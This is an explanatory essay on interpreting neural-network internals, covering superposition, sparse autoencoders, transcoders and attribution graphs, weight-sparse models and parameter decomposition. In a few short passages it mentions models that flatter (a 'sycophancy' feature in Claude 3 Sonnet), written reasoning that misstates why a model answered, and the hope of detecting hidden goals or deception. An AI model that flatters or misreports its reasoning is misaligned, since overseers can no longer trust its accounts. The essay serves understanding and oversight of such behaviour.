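# Can the internals of neural networks be translated into human concepts, and how soon?

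## What there is to translate inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many simple steps, mostly multiplication and addition. The multipliers, called weights, come from a training process that adjusts them until the outputs are good, and nobody records what any of them is for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out afterwards. They don't know what the numbers mean, but they have a large advantage over people who study brains. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can know almost everything about what an AI system computes, including what it would compute under other conditions, while nobody knows this much about a human brain.

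### The parts of a language model

Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the usual design, computes these probabilities from the input tokens.

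The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers per vocabulary entry. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For example, at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in", it can copy information from the position of "Tower". The feedforward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a grid of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple function (in the plainest version, one that sets negative values to zero), and multiplies the results by a second grid. The numbers that come out of the simple function are the neurons. After the last layer, a final grid of weights turns the list at the last position into a score for every vocabulary entry, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

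Each part of a layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, number by number, instead of replacing the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. At any point it equals the token's original list plus everything earlier layers have added. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of input. Many translation methods start from activations in the residual stream.

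The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, or dimensions, per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 131 million numbers, counting only the stream as it leaves each layer. The stream also has to carry information to later layers from far more neurons than it has dimensions. Each layer's feedforward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the count in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

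### How a direction can stand for a concept

A list of two numbers describes a point on a sheet of paper, and also the arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 4,096 numbers describes a point and an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles work the same way. Much of the field assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in this space, and the strength of the concept by how far the activation extends in that direction.

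*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives both evidence that networks represent concepts as directions and a reason they would. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. The paper's reason is that a neuron starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, so if one layer represents a concept as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step. Most other formats would take several layers to decode.

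Researchers call such a unit of meaning a feature, and they have had trouble defining it. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses a working definition of features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and notes that this is slightly circular. It sets aside the definition "a property of the input that people can understand", since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure no chemist has noticed. If features were understandable by definition, every feature would have a translation, and the only open question would be how many there are.

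A small example shows how directions work and where they run into trouble. Take an activation with two dimensions and three concepts to store: Paris, dogs and music. Two concepts could have a dimension each. Three cannot, so spread them evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- Paris = (1, 0)
- dogs = (−0.5, 0.87)
- music = (−0.5, −0.87)

Adding a concept's arrow to the activation stores the concept. Taking the dot product of the activation with that arrow reads it back. The dot product is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. An arrow of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself.

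| Concepts present | Activation | Readout for Paris | Readout for dogs | Readout for music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only Paris is present, the other two readouts should be 0 but are −0.5. This is interference, and it does no harm here because a function sets negative values to zero. When Paris and dogs occur together, each one's readout is half its true strength. When all three occur, the arrows cancel and all three readouts are 0.

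Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is useful when features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), because the bad rows of the table then seldom come up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied the sparsity. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each one produces a false positive reading of about 0.31 for the next, which a cut-off at zero no longer removes.

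Real models have far more dimensions. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of around 0.016 in size, compared with 0.5 in the example. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But interference still adds up, and with a hundred unrelated features active at once, it would be roughly 0.16 on a typical readout.

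Superposition would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that this can happen in tiny networks trained on artificial data, but the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes that superposition explains the classic cases.

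The dispute is about neurons rather than single entries of the residual stream, because there is no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. One can rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights around it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons are different because the simple function acts on each of them separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

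### Four grades of translation

Claims that researchers have "read" a network can mean very different things. It helps to separate four grades, in rising order of ambition.

The most modest goal is to detect a concept that the researcher has named in advance. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one property from activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this in 2023 on a network that played the board game Othello. As Chalmers recounts, their probes could detect from the activations whether a black tile was on square e4, and when the researchers changed the activations to match a white tile there, the network's moves changed accordingly. But training a probe requires examples with known answers, and a probe detects only the property that researchers chose to look for.

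Describing an internal state in words removes the second restriction, because the researcher supplies an activation and gets back words that nobody chose beforehand. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to use later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refine this method in *Circuits Updates*. Natural language autoencoders produce whole passages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this with the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. While the model was completing a rhymed couplet, the generated descriptions pointed to "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model reached it.

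Explaining the mechanism behind a behaviour requires more than describing a network's state. It also means tracing how the network reached that state and what the state causes. Meng and colleagues traced part of such a mechanism in 2022, in an experiment that Chalmers discusses. They gave GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and then corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the answer changed. They then put the original activations back piece by piece. Apart from activations at the very last step before the output, certain activations in a middle layer did most to restore "Paris". Researchers can then retrain that layer so that the answer becomes "Rome", and the altered model also generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

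The most ambitious grade is a complete account of what every part of the network does and how the parts together produce its behaviour on any input. Something close to this exists for toy models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* reduces transformers with one layer and no feedforward part to tables of word statistics. Some entries concern neighbouring tokens ("Barack" makes "Obama" likely), and others concern how an earlier token, together with the present one, changes the odds for the next. GPT-3 has 96 layers and includes feedforward parts, which the same researchers had found much harder to understand. Full understanding was nevertheless the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team until nearer-term safety work took precedence, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

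*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between two directions of search. One can start from a concept and look for the components that carry it, as a probe does, or start from the components and ask what role each plays. A complete account has to start from the components, because nobody can list in advance everything a network has learned. A good detector can establish that a model represents some dangerous idea, but establishing that a model has no hidden goal of any kind would require something much closer to a complete account.

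### Why finding "Paris" is not finding a belief about Paris

Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and propositional attitudes. A concept is a category or an entity, such as Paris. A proposition combines concepts into something true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it some probability. If a researcher finds a direction for Paris and sees that it is active, the model might be representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that it is not, or that somebody in a story wishes it were.

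Both steps up from concepts, first to propositions and then to attitudes, matter for safety. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the proposition could be an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as its goal, although the proposition is the same. Chalmers would like to see "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

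Existing methods fall well short of this. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features from a large learned dictionary, can list active concepts without anyone naming them first, but no dictionary could hold an entry for every proposition. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this problem by training probes for names and for countries, plus another to determine which name belongs with which country. They used these probes to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model reading about a miniature world. The method still handles only the kinds of statement its designers built in.

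In the Eiffel Tower experiment, changing one layer changed a whole family of answers, which looks like the discovery of a belief. Chalmers notes that the result is fragile. The edit works in only one direction, so the model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could make the connection in both directions.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers of mind have two main answers, and interpretability methods tend to rely on one or the other. On information theories, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with, which is what probes measure. On use theories, it depends on what the state brings about, which is what Meng and colleagues examined. Chalmers reports that few people think either is enough alone, and his example of a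 "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows why correlation can mislead. The feature is active when the model flatters, but one can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a trait of the model rather than a thought about sycophancy.

Some philosophers object that language models have no beliefs to find. Chalmers replies that the project needs only a less demanding notion, on which even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another. Some evidence now supports using the richer vocabulary of belief as well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find that it usefully describes highly capable models, and that the more capable a model is, the better its outputs can generally be predicted from an inferred belief. This behavioural finding is a reason to look for beliefs inside the network, but it does not show where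 they are or what form they take.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it states what the network represents or does, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, most obviously when a language model writes it, since language models are very good at producing text that sounds right.

Anthropic reports that one of its generated descriptions referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text. A false claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch because there is no transcript to check it against, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions and seek independent confirmation before they fully trust them. The model's own written reasoning is open to the same doubt, since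 Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that it often misstates why the model gave its answer.

An explanation that sounds odd may still be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, and calls it "implausible" rather than "false" because the network could conceivably be computing something about dogs at that point. This caution seems right. If a network relied on a property that people have no word for, a faithful explanation would sound strange, and a researcher who kept only the descriptions that made sense would discard it.

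### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which of these grades is achievable and how to reach it. Those who hope for a complete account want to break activations into learned features, describe each one and check the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues set out these steps in detail. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a network's neurons are already its legible building blocks, so researchers can study them directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead train language models to put activations into words. Others expect understanding to remain partial and would rather apply it to particular safety problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues chose this approach for their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after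 years of more ambitious reverse-engineering.

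## The case for a complete account built from learned features

Researchers who hope for a complete account assume that a network consists of features, which act on one another through the weights. They use the term "circuit" for a group of features that together do a recognisable job. If they are right, one can explain a whole network by interpreting its parts and combining the interpretations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to the cells of an organism, but add that features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

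Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. These mechanisms can be surprising. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 10 plus 4 makes 2) using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

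Many neurons, the obvious parts to start from, are polysemantic, and so are many attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. In Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah wrote that his team was concentrating on the challenge of superposition. Most of the methods below are meant to undo superposition.

### How many features fit

Superposition needs many directions that barely overlap. To see why high-dimensional spaces have so many, build an arrow in d dimensions by tossing a coin for each entry: 1/√d for heads, −1/√d for tails. The arrow has length 1. The dot product of two such arrows is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d, so most of the sum cancels and the remainder is typically about 1/√d. A standard result about coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how often the remainder is much larger:

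chance that the overlap exceeds ε ≤ 2e^(−dε²/2)

With 4,096 dimensions and an overlap limit of ε = 0.1, the chance that two random arrows exceed the limit is at most 2.6 in a billion. N arrows form about N²/2 pairs, so one can draw about 28,000 arrows before expecting a single pair to exceed it. Raising the limit to 0.2 increases that number to about 600 quadrillion. Keeping the limit at 0.1 but doubling the number of dimensions increases it to about 780 million. These figures are for arrows drawn at random, and training could arrange them better.

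Interference limits how many of these features can be active at once. Suppose a network stores 28,000 features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and a later layer treats a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5. If k features are active at strength 1, the interference on a typical readout is about √(k/4,096).

| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features that read as present |
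|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 20 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 1,500 |

If all 28,000 features were active, the interference would be about 2.6, far larger than the signal. So the network can store seven times as many features as it has dimensions only if a small fraction of them are active at once. To read an activation, one then has to work out which few of the 28,000 produced it.

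### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to do this without anyone specifying the features in advance. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list f of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each feature's arrow by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂.

- Encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

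ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The b terms are learned constants. Training lowers the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ.

Take the activation (6, 2, 1) and a dictionary of four features, one more than there are dimensions:

- A = (1, 1, 1)
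- B = (1, −1, −1)
- C = (−1, 1, −1)
- D = (−1, −1, 1)

In this example, the constants are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each arrow and divides by 3, so an activation equal to one arrow would give 1 for that arrow. The four results are 3, 1, −5/3 and −7/3, and ReLU turns the last two into 0. The decoder computes 3A + 1B = (4, 2, 2). Subtracting this from the activation leaves (2, 0, −1), so the squared error is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The squares of the activation's components sum to 41. If the average activation is zero, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 5/41, or about 0.88.

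Other strengths would give other losses. With λ = 1.5:

| Strengths of A, B, C, D | Reconstruction | Squared error | Charge for activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | (4, 2, 2) | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | (6, 2, 2) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | (6, 2, 1) | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Training would push the encoder from the first row towards the second. It would not go on to the third, which rebuilds the activation exactly, because the extra activity costs 1.5 and removes an error of only 1. Some reconstruction error is therefore there by design. (In practice researchers also control the lengths of the arrows, since a network could otherwise escape the charge by pairing long arrows with tiny strengths.)

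The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers name a feature after training by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the sparsest description of the activations is also the one in terms of the features the network uses.

The method spread because its early results were encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in October 2023. By May 2024 they had done the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of those features appeared relevant to safety.

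### From features to circuits

A dictionary of features lists a network's parts but does not show how one feature brings about another, because the features are linked through feedforward layers, where each neuron mixes many features. A transcoder is a sparse network that can replace a feedforward layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activation it was given.

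Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with x the residual stream, a the strengths of the features and ŷ the predicted output:

- a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)
- ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

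JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss again combines squared error with a penalty for activity, but each feature's penalty is now λ tanh(c × length of its arrows × strength), where c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total is roughly λ times the number of active features. Including the length of the arrows closes the loophole mentioned above.

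The researchers tried this on an 18-layer model, replacing all its feedforward parts with a transcoder of 10 million features. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the test did not reward easy guesses. Still, a substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected substitute for each prompt they study, and draw an attribution graph from it:

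1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, on the order of a hundred per token.
2. At each layer and token, add an "error node" that holds the difference between the real feedforward output and the transcoder's. Fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at the values they had on this prompt, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. The substitute now reproduces the model's output exactly, and features affect one another only through multiplication and addition, up to each feature's threshold.
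3. Draw an arrow from each feature to each later feature it directly affects. Its size is the strength of the source times the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the arrow has size 2. The arrows into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.
4. Remove whatever has little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.
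5. Group similar features by hand, then go back to the original model and check that suppressing or boosting a group has the effect the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method, using 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained direct routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped the Texas step.

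Their best-known result concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the rhyming sound activated these word features, which then raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

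To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" in the original model and boosted a "green" feature they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. The result is strong evidence that the model planned the rhyme in this couplet, because the researchers tested the original model and had expected a different result. It is weaker evidence about rhyming in general, because they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model plans only some of the time or the dictionary lacked the right features for the other poems.

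Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. According to Neuronpedia, other groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

### Where the graphs fall short

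The error nodes are the most visible gap. They contain the part of the model's activations that the learned features miss, but nobody can interpret them, so an explanation that reaches a large error node stops there.

The graphs also leave attention unexplained. The method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and had the model complete the rest. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

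The substitute can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the model's. Correcting it on one prompt guarantees only that the outputs match on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing features and comparing the effects in the model with those the graph implied. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations.

Features are usually labelled from the passages that most activate them, which gives little indication of which feature affects a model's answer, at least among features that look alike. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and have similar top activating passages. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the second does nothing. The second turned out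 to concern green as a numerical colour code, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about such codes. The researchers collected ten groups of lookalikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which feature in each group would change the model's answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, so guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the activating passages, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to.

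Some researchers are looking for other parts to break networks into because of these problems, disagreements between separately trained dictionaries, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Two newer approaches work on the weights.

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

One option is to train a network whose concepts are less entangled to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each grid to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

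The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. A node is a neuron or a similarly small unit, and removing one means freezing it at its average value. The remaining nodes formed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

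The entire circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron near the input detects a quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The sign of that value determines which mark the model outputs.

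The researchers used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict a failure in the full model. The circuit measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat and close too few brackets. The model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction that also holds for models the researchers had not taken apart is more convincing than a neat diagram.

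In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers extended the approach to single weights. They could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which they could not do in ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. The researchers spent about a day working out each of three circuits by hand, and had picked those three because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes.

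They hope to get around the cost with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary model that has already been trained. In an early test, they changed the value representing the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to output the other type. They suggest building a sparse partner like this for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, rather than for everything a frontier model does.

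### Taking the weights apart

The company Goodfire works on ordinary networks and decomposes their weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder computes in a different way from the network it imitates, so an explanation in terms of its features is hard to connect to the weights that do the computing. Their alternative, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each grid of weights as a sum of very simple grids:

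W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how far its input extends along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The grid can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

A grid of weights has endless decompositions of this kind, so the training process has to select a good one. It searches for simple subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any given input. Removing any combination of the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter, wholly or partly, must also leave the output much the same.

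This last requirement rules out components that only store the network's outputs. A decomposition could have a separate component for every passage in the training data, each built to reproduce the network's output on that passage alone. With only the relevant component switched on, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would form a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. Switching on a few of the supposedly irrelevant components would ruin the output. VPD searches for such damaging combinations during training, which is the "adversarial" part of the method. Apollo Research reported that an earlier version of the approach worked on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning.

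*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The paper reports about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Making more subcomponents available did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries kept splitting broad features into narrower ones. VPD also handles attention layers, where the subcomponents usually span several heads.

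The researchers measure a reconstruction by how far into its training the original model predicted text equally well. With all subcomponents switched on, the reconstruction matches the model after 82% of its training. With only the important ones switched on, the figure is between 8% and 12%, and with the others partly removed at random, it is 27%. For comparison, the researchers cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that scored 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but GPT-4 is a vastly larger model, so this comparison is weak evidence. VPD reconstructed more of the same small model than transcoders did, with fewer active parts, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods for the same objective.

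One example shows how easily a circuit can be mistaken for the mechanism behind a prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that form two sensible pathways, one that carries information about the princess's gender forward and another that responds to "lost" by favouring pronouns. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to bring back the other subcomponents, it fell below 0.0005. A graph that withstood the search much better needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443. The researchers did not try to explain all 150. They believe that much of the earlier work on circuits, which lacked such a search, has the same weakness.

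They also used the decomposition to edit the model. Rewriting one subcomponent made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, with no further training. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they chose an easy case. In announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* is more cautious, saying that scaling will probably require further changes to the technique.

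### Can anyone understand a whole network?

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares methods that only test behaviour to debugging a program by printing occasional values, which gives a little information but may mislead the programmer. A proper debugger reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer did not know about. He also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from present ones, so a safety technique is more likely to keep working, or at least to show signs of failing before it does, if people know why it works.

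The sharpest objection comes from a commenter on his essay, who argues that a network has absorbed more detail about the world than any person can hold. Answering one question at a time does not avoid this problem, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would overturn it. Approximate arguments are hard too, because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than before, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic approach.

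Gao concedes in the essay that full understanding has no watertight definition and may be impossible, but he argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. As a sign of progress, he compares his team's results with a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for one simple behaviour. That circuit contained over two dozen whole attention heads, with 64 channels each, and left the feedforward parts unexplained. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained its models to be readable. His next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which he thinks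 would help researchers learn how to tackle GPT-2.

Others rely on automation. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* proposes that language models do the tedious work of sorting and describing a network's parts, so that interpretability can keep pace as models grow. This would help with the volume of detail, but the account could be complete, with a correct description of every part, without any person understanding the whole. People would also have to trust the models that wrote the descriptions.

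Goodfire is also optimistic because researchers can observe and alter everything inside a network, which biologists cannot do with an organism, and because very few people have tried. The company guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* gives a figure of 100 to 200 people working on this programme. More people would help if the obstacle is a lack of effort. Gao and colleagues also consider a worse possibility, that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

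## The case that a network's own neurons can be read directly

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they don't expect a network's own neurons to make sense. If they did, researchers could study the network itself instead of an approximation of it, and their graphs would need no error nodes. Late in 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic published evidence that neurons are much more readable than most of the field believed.

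### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early interpretability work focused on image classifiers, especially InceptionV1. Researchers collected the images that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what they had in common. Many neurons matched recognisable concepts, but one famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

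Superposition seemed to explain this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Such a network can represent almost any two things in one neuron as long as they rarely occur together. A researcher who knew one thing that a neuron responds to could then infer very little about the others.

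Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. The first neuron still responds to both cats and cars, because the features don't line up with the neurons.

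Neurons looked even harder to interpret in language models than in image models. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

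### A different reading of the old evidence

Cammarata helped produce much of this evidence, and in October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread it. He now thinks the car circuit was ordinary generalisation, because no later neuron reads the supposed pattern across the dog neurons. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

His own explanation for most of the remaining cases is "recursive generalization". A neuron first learns to detect one thing, then something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also detected the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

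This explanation deserves a little caution, because a determined reader can link almost any two things by a chain of small steps. Cammarata has better evidence from retraining the original InceptionV1, where he picked the least legible neurons he could find and followed how they developed. They had spread to related things, whereas superposition would allow a neuron to take on unrelated ones.

He also trained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. With the model size and training data unchanged, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, the smallest versions should have had the most tangled neurons, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts. For example, a small version might have one neuron for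 many kinds of cars, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars.

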